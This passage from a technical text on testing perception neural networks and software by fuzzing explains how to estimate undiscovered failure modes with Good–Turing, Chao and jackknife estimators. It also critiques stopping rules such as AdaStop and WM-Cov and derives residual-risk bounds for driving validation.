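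Agreement between repeats can also guide how much testing to do. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks that compare fuzzers. The more consistent a benchmark's outcomes were, the shorter its campaigns or the smaller its sample of programs could be while still giving a similar result.

Repeated runs measure only the variation caused by what changes between them. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared 13 ways of choosing which inputs to check when people can label only a few. They tested language models that classify computer code. They had each method pick 200 inputs from a fixed labelled collection and repeated this 30 times with the same trained models, so only the selection changed. The repeats can't show how the results would change with retrained models or other code.

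Their summary figures also combine results from all the models. For random selection on the task of spotting duplicated code, they report a median of about 41 failures and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) of about 34. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences between the models. The three models for this task had accuracies of 75, 99 and 66 per cent, so 200 random inputs should contain about 49, 2 and 69 failures, and chance would typically change each count by 7 or less. A tester with several perception systems should report a separate interval for each.

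### What a mean can hide

An interval around a mean curve can show either the uncertainty of the mean or the spread of individual campaigns. The uncertainty of the mean shrinks as campaigns accumulate, and with ten campaigns of EfficientPS it would be about 7 failures (22 divided by the square root of ten). The spread stays near 22 failures however many campaigns there are. A developer who plans to run one more campaign needs the spread, and the plot should be labeled to show which interval it uses.

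Even the right interval can be misleading for failure modes. In the earlier example with 20 failure modes, a campaign of 150,000 tests finds 16.7 of them on average. Ten campaigns would almost certainly find all 20 between them, because each misses a different few. A plot of the mean would end at 16.7 and not show that the tester already has examples of every mode.

A rarer mode almost disappears from the average. If it shows up in one test in a million, a campaign of 150,000 tests has a 14 per cent chance of finding it. If one campaign in ten finds it, the mean rises by only a tenth of a mode, which is hard to see on a plot. But that mode may be the most important result of all ten campaigns. The tester should therefore report the number of distinct modes found across all campaigns and how many campaigns found each one. With only ten campaigns, the plot can also show all ten curves behind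 the mean.

Averaging doesn't help if the count itself is a poor measure. For another program, cxxfilt, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's deduplication had counted as unique. When they applied the program's later bug fixes one by one, nine fixes together eliminated every crash. AFLFast had found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL, but in any given run it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

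Combining failure modes across campaigns also requires using the same groups for every campaign. If a clustering algorithm groups each campaign's failures separately, group 7 in one campaign may not match any group in another. A tester who has not fixed the groups in advance should pool the failures from all campaigns before clustering them.

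## Estimating the failure modes not yet found

A tester who has grouped a campaign's failures by failure mode knows how many tests revealed each mode. The tester can use the modes that appeared only once or twice to estimate how rare the undiscovered modes are and, to some extent, how many there are.

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rain forest, so they use the catch to estimate how many species they missed. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 arthropods from 6,144 species. Böhme proposed estimating undiscovered software behaviours the same way, treating each test as a caught animal and the behaviour it triggers as its species. For a perception system, the species are the failure modes, as defined by the tester's fixed grouping rule.

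Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species in the sample carry almost all the information about the missing ones. A mode that 400 tests revealed would have turned up in almost any campaign of that length, so it gives no clue to what is missing. But if only one test revealed a mode, the campaign could easily have missed it, and probably did miss others like it. Ecologists call species seen once singletons and species seen twice doubletons, and write their numbers as $f_1$ and $f_2$.

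The estimates cover only the modes that the generator can reveal.

### The chance that the next test reveals a new mode

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the simplest estimate during the Second World War while breaking the German Enigma code. After $n$ tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals a new mode, is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

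To see why, suppose we pick one test from the campaign at random. The chance that it was the only test to reveal its mode is $f_1/n$. Such a test would have revealed a new mode if it had come last. When tests are drawn independently at random, each is equally likely to come last, so $f_1/n$ estimates the chance that the last test reveals a new mode. The chance is almost the same for the next test.

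In the earlier example of 20 failure modes, a campaign of 150,000 tests finds 16.7 modes on average, with $f_1$ about 5.0 and $f_2$ about 3.8. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new mode is therefore 5.0/150,000, or about one in 30,000. This matches the true chance, because 3.3 modes are missing on average and each appears in one test in 100,000. The failure rate alone gave a much looser limit of one in 194.

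The same reasoning works for each mutation separately. For example, a tester can count the singletons whose only test added a car and divide by the number of tests that added a car. This estimates the chance that another such test would reveal a new mode, and helps show which mutations are still productive. If one image can reveal two modes, such as a mislabelled bus and a mislabelled wall, $f_1/n$ estimates the average number of new modes per test instead of the chance that a test reveals one.

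### How many modes are missing

A discovery probability doesn't determine how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Three modes that each appear in one test in 100,000 produce discoveries at the same rate as 30 modes that each appear in one test in a million.

The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the total from $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose that every rare mode appears $\lambda$ times on average in a campaign of this length. Its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are then $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}$. The number of singletons should therefore be $\lambda$ times the number of missing modes, $f_0$, and the number of doubletons should be $\lambda/2$ times the number of singletons. The tester can work out $\lambda$ from the two known counts and use it to find the unknown one:

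$$\lambda \approx \frac{2f_2}{f_1}, \qquad f_0 \approx \frac{f_1}{\lambda} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Adding this to the number of modes found gives the Chao estimate of the total. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1.5, the estimate of missing modes is 3.3, and the total comes to 20, which is correct. If there are no doubletons, a variant of the formula estimates the missing modes as $f_1(f_1-1)/2$.

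The result is exact here only because the 15 rare modes are all equally rare. If they differ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that, in terms of expected counts,

$$f_1^2 \le 2 f_0 f_2$$

so the formula gives too few missing modes, never too many. That is why it is a lower bound, although the chance variation in a real campaign can still push it above the truth.

The first-order jackknife uses a different assumption. Taking a random test out of the campaign loses $f_1/n$ modes on average, so that is roughly what the last test added. The method assumes that the number of missing modes is proportional to $1/n$, which means that it halves whenever the number of tests doubles. If $c/n$ modes are missing after $n$ tests, the last test closed the gap by

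$$\frac{c}{n-1} - \frac{c}{n} = \frac{c}{n(n-1)}$$

Setting this equal to $f_1/n$ gives $c/n = f_1(n-1)/n$, which is practically $f_1$. The estimated total is therefore the number of modes found plus the number of singletons, or 21.7 in the example. This is slightly too high because the gap is now closing faster than the method assumes. The gap roughly halves, from 7.1 missing modes to 3.3, when the number of tests doubles from 75,000 to 150,000, but falls to 0.7 when it doubles again to 300,000.

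Both totals can be far too low if some modes are much rarer than the rest. Suppose the system has another 30 modes that each appear in one test in 10 million. The table shows the results after 150,000 tests, calculated from the expected values of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

| | Original system | With 30 much rarer modes |
|---|---|---|
| True number of modes | 20 | 50 |
| Modes found | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Chao estimate of the total | 20.0 | 21.1 |
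| Jackknife estimate of the total | 21.7 | 22.6 |
| Good–Turing estimate for the next test | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| True chance for the next test | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

The Good–Turing estimate is still correct because the 30 extra modes barely affect the next test, but the two estimates of the total miss nearly all of them. A campaign therefore provides good evidence of how often new modes will appear in the near future, but very little evidence of how many exist.

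### How much one campaign can vary

These figures are averages over many campaigns, and a tester usually has only one. In about 95 per cent of campaigns of the original system, $f_1$ would be between 2 and 8, so the Good–Turing estimate would be between one in 75,000 and one in 19,000. The Chao estimate varies even more because it squares one small count and divides by another. The next table shows three ordinary outcomes for the same system. In each, the campaign has found 17 of the 20 modes, and the true chance of a new one is about one in 33,000.

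| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Good–Turing | Chao total | Jackknife total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 50,000 | 17.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 20.1 | 22 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 in 21,000 | 29.3 | 24 |

A tester who got the first outcome would think the campaign was almost finished, while one who got the last would think 12 modes were missing.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) calls this sensitivity "fragility" and proposes a correction. When singletons make up much of a small sample, the method moves the estimated discovery probability towards a neutral value of one half. In 360 experiments with artificial distributions and word counts from large text collections, this made the estimates more stable where singletons dominated. One half is a poor neutral value for a fuzzing campaign, though, where new modes appear once in tens of thousands of tests. It would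 be simpler to report $f_1$ and $f_2$ along with a range for each estimate.

### How the estimates did on conventional software

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours each. The species were the paths that inputs took through the code. Böhme used the figure at 100 hours as the "true total", so the estimates were almost bound to agree with it by the end. The Chao estimate came within 10 per cent of that total in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. When Böhme continued fuzzing one of the programs, libxml2, to 800 hours, the average number of paths rose from 7,656 to 10,846.

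In the week-long campaign on an image library described earlier, the Chao estimate of total paths was probably too high after 12 hours and was too low after 24. At 12 hours, the fuzzer AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, which gives an estimate of about 6,370. At 24 hours there were only 95 singletons and 42 doubletons, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200, which put the campaign at 98 per cent complete. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths.

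In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues carried out a much larger test. They first asked whether a long campaign ever reaches a visible ceiling, using week-long campaigns from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. The campaigns covered 32 programs and 11 fuzzers and used more than a century of processor time. For each program, the researchers plotted the average number of code branches reached against time on a logarithmic axis. Only one program, jsoncpp, showed a ceiling. For 22 of the others, the curve was a straight rising line, which appears to level off on an ordinary time axis.

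They then compared seven estimators of the number of reachable basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to finish. Three were of Chao's type and two were jackknifes, and all used versions of the formulas that allow one input to reach many blocks. For five small programs of 173 to 570 lines, the fuzzer AFL++ reached every block it could within a million tests, so the researchers knew the true total. The estimates were too low at first. In two programs the fuzzer found no new blocks for a long time, and the estimates stayed too low until it did. They then rose above the true total before settling. After this early period, all but one of the estimators came within 15 per cent of the true total on average, and the jackknifes did best.

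The results were much worse for six real programs that AFL++ tested for a week each. The table shows average results for the video program ffmpeg.

| Length of campaign | Blocks reached | Chao estimate of the total | First-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13,900 | 13,975 | 13,943 |
| 3 hours | 15,087 | 16,011 | 15,133 |
| 1 day | 15,296 | 17,237 | 15,362 |
| 1 week | 22,555 | 31,047 | 22,774 |

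After a day, the jackknife estimate implied that the campaign was more than 99 per cent complete, yet by the end of the week AFL++ had reached almost 50 per cent more blocks. Liyanage and colleagues call such estimates "false peaks", after the points climbers mistake for a summit. Across the six programs, AFL++'s coverage at the end of the week exceeded all 18 of the first-order jackknife estimates from the first day, and 14 of the 18 from the standard Chao formula.

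For jsoncpp, all seven estimates after three hours equalled the 1,095 blocks already reached, leaving none to find. But AFL++ reached 1,113 by the end of the day and 1,124 by the end of the week. When hardly any singletons are left, every formula gives a total close to what the campaign has already found, whether or not more remains to be found.

### Adaptive bias

All the formulas assume that each mode's chance of appearing stays fixed. AFL and AFL++ violate this assumption because they save inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them. Using earlier results to choose later tests introduces an error into the estimate called adaptive bias. For instance, many programs read a file only if it begins with certain identifying bytes. Until the fuzzer produces those bytes by luck, the code that runs after this check is nearly unreachable, and the singletons come only from the code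 before it. Once the fuzzer produces them, a whole region of code becomes reachable at once. In one of the ten campaigns on the image library, the count rose suddenly from about 2,000 paths to 2,500 after about 65 hours.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, measure adaptive bias by running a fuzzer with and without feedback. If $S_G(n)$ and $S_B(n)$ are the numbers of species found after $n$ inputs with and without it, the bias at that point is

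$$\Gamma(n) = [S_G(n+1)-S_G(n)] - [S_B(n+1)-S_B(n)]$$

This is the number of extra discoveries per input that the feedback produces. Böhme expects it to shrink during a campaign, because the fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it discovers something and discoveries become rarer.

The 2022 perception fuzzer draws its tests independently at random, so it has no adaptive bias. Guided fuzzers for neural networks, such as DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, lack this advantage. A tester can also lose this advantage by adding photographs or retraining the network partway through a campaign, and should then restart the counts.

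But removing adaptive bias doesn't make the totals reliable. Liyanage and colleagues checked this by simulating unguided campaigns on the same six real programs. They worked out how often inputs had reached each block during the week, then drew blocks at random with those fixed frequencies, so the true total was the number of blocks AFL++ had reached that week. The estimates were almost uninformative about this total until the simulated campaign had run about a tenth of the tests needed to reach it. After that they came within 3 per cent. If a campaign needs 30 days to find everything, the jackknife becomes accurate after about three, but a tester who doesn't know the campaign needs 30 days can't tell when the estimate has become accurate.

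### Waiting until singletons equal doubletons

One proposed sign of that point is that $f_1$ has fallen to the level of $f_2$. Liyanage suggested in a 2023 doctoral thesis that by then feedback has little effect and at most $f_1$ species are missing. If so, the jackknife total would be an upper limit from then on.

The thesis proves this for equally likely species. The two counts are then equal when $\lambda = 2$, and the expected number of missing species is $f_1/\lambda$, or half of $f_1$. In the example, this happens after about 200,000 tests, with 4.1 singletons and 2.0 missing modes.

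The rule can fail badly when some species are much rarer than others. In the system with 30 much rarer modes, the expected values of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both about 3.9 after about 245,000 tests, but about 31 modes are still undiscovered. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can exist but expect them to be uncommon in real programs. The rule is also less reliable when counts are small. A large program has thousands of blocks, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ change fairly smoothly, but a perception system may have only a handful of singletons. In the original example, chance alone already makes $f_1$ no larger than $f_2$ in about 40 per cent of campaigns after 150,000 tests.

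In a 2026 registered report, written before the experiment is run, Attanayake and colleagues describe how they will test the rule. They will run AFL++ with and without feedback on the same real programs and check whether the two sets of estimates agree once $f_1$ equals $f_2$. They will also fuzz ten artificial programs with a known number of reachable parts, each for a week in 30 separate trials.

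Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, had already registered a broader check of 12 estimators. It uses 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, to see how often the true total falls inside an estimator's 90 per cent interval. For 32 real programs, whose totals are unknown, they plan to change the unit of counting. A singleton might be a block of code that the fuzzer reached in only one 15-minute period, or in only one 60-minute period, and a reliable estimator should give about the same total either way. A perception tester could try this without running more tests by counting failure modes per batch of 1,000 tests as well as per test.

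No results from either plan seem to have appeared so far.

### Extra difficulties with neural networks

For a neural network, every estimate depends on how the tester chooses to group the failures. The table shows typical values of $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the resulting estimates, for the 477 failures of EfficientPS under each of the three earlier grouping rules. The figures again rest on the assumption that failures spread evenly over the possible groups.

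| Grouping rule | Groups found | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Expected wait for a new group | Chao total | Jackknife total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 19 | 0 | 0 | practically endless | 19 | 19 |
| Pair of true and wrong class | 257 | 118 | 83 | 1,270 tests | about 340 | 375 |
| 18 yes-or-no scene features | 477 | 477 | 0 | 314 tests | about 114,000 | 954 |

The failures are the same in every row. With the finest rule, the two estimates of the total differ by a factor of more than 100, a sign that the data contain almost no information about that total.

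Clustering algorithms can also distort the counts directly. If an algorithm requires at least three failures per cluster, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are always zero, so all three estimates imply that the campaign is complete. An algorithm that splits one real mode into several often creates singletons, which raise $f_1$ and make the campaign look less complete than it is.

False positives also inflate $f_1$, because an unusual flaw in one image can look like a new mode seen once. Suppose the example includes five of them, doubling $f_1$ to 10 and leaving $f_2$ at 3.8. The Good–Turing estimate doubles to one new mode per 15,000 tests, but the Chao estimate of missing modes quadruples from 3.3 to 13.3 because it depends on the square of $f_1$.

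Checking the rare modes takes little work because they contain few images. A person can look at every singleton and doubleton, discard the unrealistic pictures, and ask whether any of the others belong to a larger group. Modes with three or four images are worth checking too, since removing false positives can shrink a mode, for example from a doubleton to a singleton. This is a better use of reviewing time than sampling failures at random, as Woodlief and colleagues did for their moderate failures, because most of a random sample would come from common modes that don't affect the estimates.

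### A limit calculated before testing

The estimates described so far use a campaign's results, but the limit in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* requires only the number of goals, such as the statements in a program. It comes from the theory of how many examples a learning algorithm needs.

Imagine that after $m$ tests the tester sums up each goal in one of three ways: every test reached it, no test did, or some did. With $G$ goals there are $3^G$ possible summaries. Call a summary bad if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible tests would contradict it. The chance that a given bad summary survives $m$ random tests is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad summary survives is therefore below $3^G e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, the tester needs

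$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(G\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A test that reaches a goal for the first time is inconsistent with the summary, so $\varepsilon$ is also an upper bound on the discovery probability. For a program of 16 code blocks, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10 per cent, the formula gives 199 tests.

The limit worked well for code. One experiment used 2,400 simulated drives by an autonomous driving program. For 31 of 32 source files, random samples of the calculated size reached the same share of statements as all 2,400 drives, and for the other file the difference was one percentage point. The researchers also tested 7,198 Java classes. In 99.7 per cent of those that ran successfully, doubling the number of tests raised coverage by no more than 10 percentage points. The 22 exceptions may contain large sections of code that run only under rare conditions.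 But a neural network runs much the same code whatever is in the picture, so testers can learn little about its perception errors from reaching every statement.

To apply the formula to failure modes, the tester needs a complete list of goals in advance. Pairs of true and wrong class provide such a list, with 342 possible pairs, but clustering can't because its groups are formed from the failures themselves. To limit the discovery probability to one in 30,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would need about 11.4 million tests, which would take EfficientPS almost four months on one machine. With the 150,000 tests in the 2022 study, the formula gives a limit of about one in 400, which is hardly better than the one in 314 given by EfficientPS's failure rate alone.

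## Deciding when to stop

Whether to run another test depends on the chance that it reveals a new failure mode, what the test costs, and what finding a new mode is worth. Many testers decide by feel. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is used in certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The individual security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

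### The price of the next failure mode

Suppose a test costs $c$, a new failure mode is worth $v$, and the next test reveals one with chance $p$. The test gains $pv$ on average, so it is worth running as long as

$$pv > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{c}{p} < v$$

The quantity $c/p$ is the average price of the next find.

For the systems in the 2022 study, most of $c$ is computing time. Making a test took about 0.45 seconds, averaged over the three mutations. Adding the running times given earlier brings the total to about 3.9 seconds per test for NVIDIA SemSeg and just over 1 second for HRNetV2+OCR. Woodlief and colleagues didn't group their failures into modes, so the real discovery probability is unknown. A substitute is the Good–Turing estimate from the earlier example with 20 failure modes, which was one new mode per 30,000 tests after 150,000 tests. At that rate, finding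 the next mode would take about 32 machine-hours on NVIDIA SemSeg and about 9 on HRNetV2+OCR.

The price climbs steeply as the campaign goes on.

| Tests already run | Tests per new mode | Machine-hours per new mode, NVIDIA SemSeg | Machine-hours per new mode, HRNetV2+OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 14,000 | 15 | 4 |
| 150,000 | 30,000 | 32 | 9 |
| 300,000 | 134,000 | 144 | 39 |
| 600,000 | 2.7 million | 2,900 | 780 |

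The last row is an average over many campaigns. Most of them have nothing left to find by then, but the tester cannot know this.

Human review adds to the machine cost, because someone has to look at each failing image, decide whether it is realistic and assign it to a group. In 30,000 tests, NVIDIA SemSeg would fail about 42 times and EfficientPS about 95 times. Suppose each image takes a minute to review, an engineer costs $60 an hour and a machine costs $2 an hour. Finding the next mode then costs about $107 on NVIDIA SemSeg and $117 on EfficientPS, even though EfficientPS runs three times as fast. If half of the new modes are false positives, each real one costs twice as much.

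A company that builds driving systems would surely pay a few hundred dollars to learn of a real weakness, so at one new failure mode per 30,000 tests, the cost rule still favors continuing.

Testers usually decide about batches of tests, and for a batch the current price is too optimistic. Böhme gives a formula for the number of new modes to expect from $m$ more tests, where $f_0$ is the estimated number of missing modes:

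$$f_0\left[1-\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n f_0+f_1}\right)^{m}\right]$$

In the example, $f_1$ is about 5.0 and $f_0$ about 3.3, so another 150,000 tests should reveal about 2.6 modes. Those tests would take 161 hours on NVIDIA SemSeg, or 62 hours per mode, nearly twice the time needed for the first. It makes sense to run tests in smaller batches and recalculate after each one. The formula is only as good as the estimate of missing modes, which can be poor.

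### A stopping rule based on recent failures

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, apply the same cost rule to a related problem. A developer has a trained image classifier and thousands of unlabelled photographs, and pays a person to label them one at a time. A fault is a photograph that the network classifies wrongly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every photograph by how unsure the network is about it. If the network gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$, the score is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is near zero when one class gets almost all the probability.
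2. Have the person label the photograph with the highest remaining score, and record a 1 if the network was wrong and a 0 if it was right.
3. Average the last 20 records to estimate the current fault rate.
4. Once there are at least 50 labels, stop as soon as this average falls below $c/v$.

Shen and colleagues set the cost of a label at 1 and the value of a fault at 20, so the threshold was 0.05. Their main test used a ResNet-20 network that misclassifies 1,196 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. AdaStop stopped the labelling after 2,348 images (23.5 per cent), when it had found 945 of the faults (79.0 per cent). The net value was $20 \times 945 - 2{,}348 = 16{,}552$, compared with 13,920 for labelling everything. Across three datasets and four network designs, the rule found 65 to 84 per cent of the faults using 9 to 30 per cent of the labels. It continued for longer when the network was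 less accurate, using 64.7 per cent of the labels for one that misclassified 30 per cent of the images.

This is a good result for saving labels, but it transfers badly to fuzzing. AdaStop counts misclassified images, so the hundredth truck labelled as a building counts as much as the first. The 251 faults it missed were also those where the network was most confident in its wrong answer, because the uncertain images came first, and they could include an entire kind of error. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the fault rate may not fall as they assume when failures form several separate clusters.

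The rate falls only because of the ordering. When Shen and colleagues labelled images in random order, the chance of a fault stayed at about 12 per cent throughout. Each label then gained 2.4 on average and cost 1, so the cost rule favours labelling all 10,000. But AdaStop stopped after about 110 images, with about 14 faults found and a net value of roughly 180. It stopped because 20 images in a row had no fault, which happens by chance in 8 per cent of groups of 20. A random fuzzer also has no ordering, and its failures are much rarer. A tester who used the same settings to look for failing tests of NVIDIA SemSeg would have a 97 per cent chance of stopping at the 50th test.

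A window of 20 labels is also too short for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 to behave differently. The average of 20 zeros and ones can only be a multiple of 0.05, so each of these thresholds stops labelling after 20 labels in a row without a fault. Shen and colleagues found that all these thresholds gave the same stopping point. The arithmetic guarantees this, although they attribute it to sharp drops in the fault rate. If a fault is worth 100 labels instead of 20, the threshold should be 0.01, and labelling everything would give a net value of 109,600. AdaStop would still stop at 2,348 labels, for a net value of 92,152.

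Shen and colleagues compared several stopping rules on the same network, with the same values for a fault and a label.

| Stopping rule | Labels used | Faults found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 below 0.05 | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| The same, with a waiting period of 5 labels | 27.6% | 85.4% | 17,659 |
| 50 labels in a row without a fault | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 labels in a row without a fault | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
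| Upper confidence limit on the fault rate below 0.05 | 60.3% | 99.0% | 17,647 |
| Label everything | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

Waiting for 50 fault-free labels, like every other early-stopping rule in the table, gave a higher net value than the default rule, which stopped too soon by its own standard.

A tester could keep the cost rule but record a 1 only when a test finds a new failure mode. The window would then have to be far longer. If one test in 30,000 finds a new mode on average, a window of 30,000 tests will contain no new modes more than a third of the time, so even that is too short for a reliable estimate.

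### Rules with several conditions

Testers of ordinary software usually stop when the number of crashes or the amount of code reached has not risen for some time. In *Green Fuzzing*, Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to predict which functions of a C program are likely to contain security flaws, and stopped when the fuzzer no longer reached new functions of that kind. They ran 1,280 campaigns on 30 programs with 240 known security bugs. Campaigns planned for 24 hours ended 6 to 12 hours earlier than under the usual rules and missed, on average, fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs. A perception tester could do something similar by counting only failure modes that involve people, vehicles or the edge of the road, though nobody seems to have tried it.

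Other stopping rules require several signs at once. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two for a simulated motorway scenario in which another car cuts in front of the tested one. Tests vary in the starting distance between the cars, the other car's speed and the duration of its lane change. The search favours tests near the boundary between safe and dangerous combinations of these values.

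To decide when to stop, Wu and colleagues divide the range of possible tests into a grid. They set aside one completed test from each occupied cell and train a network on the rest to predict which tests are dangerous. The search ends when both of these conditions hold:

- The tests set aside occupy at least 80 per cent of the cells.
- The network's predictions for them have an $F_2$ score of at least 0.9.

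The score combines precision $P$, the share of predicted dangers that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real dangers that the network predicts. It gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The search stopped at 2,750 tests. Wu and colleagues had also simulated a full grid of 27,000 combinations, so they could check whether the search stopped at the right time. Predictions for the full grid had just reached a score of 0.9. The score on the tests set aside had passed 0.9 several times before that, while predictions for the full grid were still poor, but the coverage condition kept the search going each time.

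That is direct evidence for requiring two signs, but it comes from a single easy case. All the dangerous tests lay in one region. Wu and colleagues compared two tests from far-apart parts of it and found the same cause in both, a car that braked too late. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can be used to judge when a search has mapped one failure mode, but it doesn't show that the rule works for judging when a search has found them all. The 20 per cent of cells without a test could also contain a small second dangerous region. The grid becomes impractical with more parameters, since ten steps for each of three parameters make 1,000 cells and ten steps for each of ten make 10 billion. Pasted street images have no natural grid.

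*WM-Cov* has the longest list of conditions. It is a method for testing driving software inside a world model, a generative simulator in which the surrounding traffic and camera images respond to what the tested car does. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose that a tester may stop when all of the following hold over a recent window of tests:

- Coverage of the required kinds of situation has almost stopped growing.
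- Almost no new valid failure modes are appearing.
- The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow.
- The share of artifacts, meaning failures that the simulator itself caused, is below a set limit.
- No required kind of situation is still missing.

Any stopping rule should include the condition on artifacts, because most of the events in a raw count can be artifacts. In one pool of 1,219 simulated events that looked dangerous, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artifacts.

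The experiment tested only the parts of the rule that concern coverage, new failure modes and the artifact rate, using tests chosen from a pool built to resemble a world model's output. This version stopped after 66 tests and selected no artifacts, while a method that used only coverage needed 109 and selected some. But a finite pool with six failure modes is bound to run out of new ones quickly, and a real generator might not. The omitted condition on uncertainty would also have been hard to meet with so few tests. If half of 66 random tests failed, the 95 per cent interval for the failure probability would be about 24 percentage points wide.

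Every rule that counts new failure modes requires people to agree on which failures are new, or they won't agree on when new failures have stopped. In a check of 141 sampled events, the labels identified artifacts perfectly, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41 per cent, mainly because of disagreements about what counted as a duplicate. Cui and colleagues don't claim that meeting their conditions makes a system safe.

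### Unproductive testing and safe systems

Whether further testing is productive is a separate question from whether the system is safe enough. EfficientPS failed about once in 314 tests. If all those failures belonged to known modes, more testing would reveal nothing new, but the system would keep failing at the same rate until someone repaired it. Conversely, a system may already be safe enough for its purpose while a campaign that uses few resources still finds a minor new failure mode every day.

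Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk assessors are willing to accept. Neither coverage nor the number of bugs found measures that risk. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

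The value $v$ of a new failure mode in the cost rule should therefore depend on how often the mode would occur on the road and how much harm it would do. A tester who gives every mode the same value may spend a large budget on faults that hardly matter.

### What a run without a find establishes

The limit for flat stretches of a discovery curve, about three divided by the number of tests, comes from a short calculation. If the unrevealed failure modes have a combined chance $p$ of appearing in a test, the chance that $k$ independent random tests all miss them is

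$$(1-p)^k \le e^{-pk}$$

If this chance is to be at least 5 per cent, then $e^{-pk}$ must be at least 0.05, so

$$p \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

If 90,000 tests in a row find no new mode, the chance that a further test will find one is at most one in 30,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Running that many tests takes about 97 machine-hours on NVIDIA SemSeg and 26 on HRNetV2+OCR.

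The bound also explains why AdaStop's default stopped testing too early. After 20 labels without a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, nearly three times the intended threshold of 5 per cent. After 50, the upper limit is about 6 per cent, close to the threshold. The match is only approximate because AdaStop doesn't choose its images at random.

Safety engineers use the same formula for driving distance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss its use in ISO 21448, an international standard on dangers that arise from a vehicle's insufficient performance or specification, even when nothing has broken. The standard's example is automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, so the example requires unintended braking to be no more frequent than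 the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If $A$ is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse, the car must cover

$$d = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

without a single unintended braking. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, this is about $3/A$. If the acceptable rate were one event per million kilometres, the car would have to drive 3 million kilometres without one, or 4.6 million for 99 per cent confidence. Betschinske and colleagues give the confidence in the standard's own example as 67 per cent and say that 99 per cent would take 4.6 times the distance. That factor fits 63 per cent better, the level at which the required distance is exactly $1/A$.

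A developer can also decide beforehand to allow one event, but the distance then rises to about $4.7/A$.

### Why repeated checking weakens the bound

The 5 per cent applies to one test of a length fixed in advance. In the procedure Betschinske and colleagues describe, a car fails if it brakes wrongly before the test ends. The developer may have to modify the system, depending on how serious the event was, and then starts a new test from zero. The developer can't extend the old test, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

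Restarting the test after each failure greatly raises the chance of passing. Suppose a car brakes wrongly once per million kilometres on average, exactly at the limit, and the developer restarts after each event without changing anything. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 3 million kilometres without an event, so ten attempts give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. A developer who keeps restarting will eventually pass, after about 19 million kilometres on average.

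A tester who watches a discovery curve and stops at the first flat stretch of $k$ tests does much the same thing. The error is often smaller for failure modes, because each find removes one mode from those still missing and lowers the discovery probability. In the 20-mode example, stopping at the first run of 60,000 tests without a find would give a false bound in about 6 per cent of campaigns. But if a system has thousands of very rare modes, each find barely changes the discovery probability, and the error can grow almost as it does on the road.

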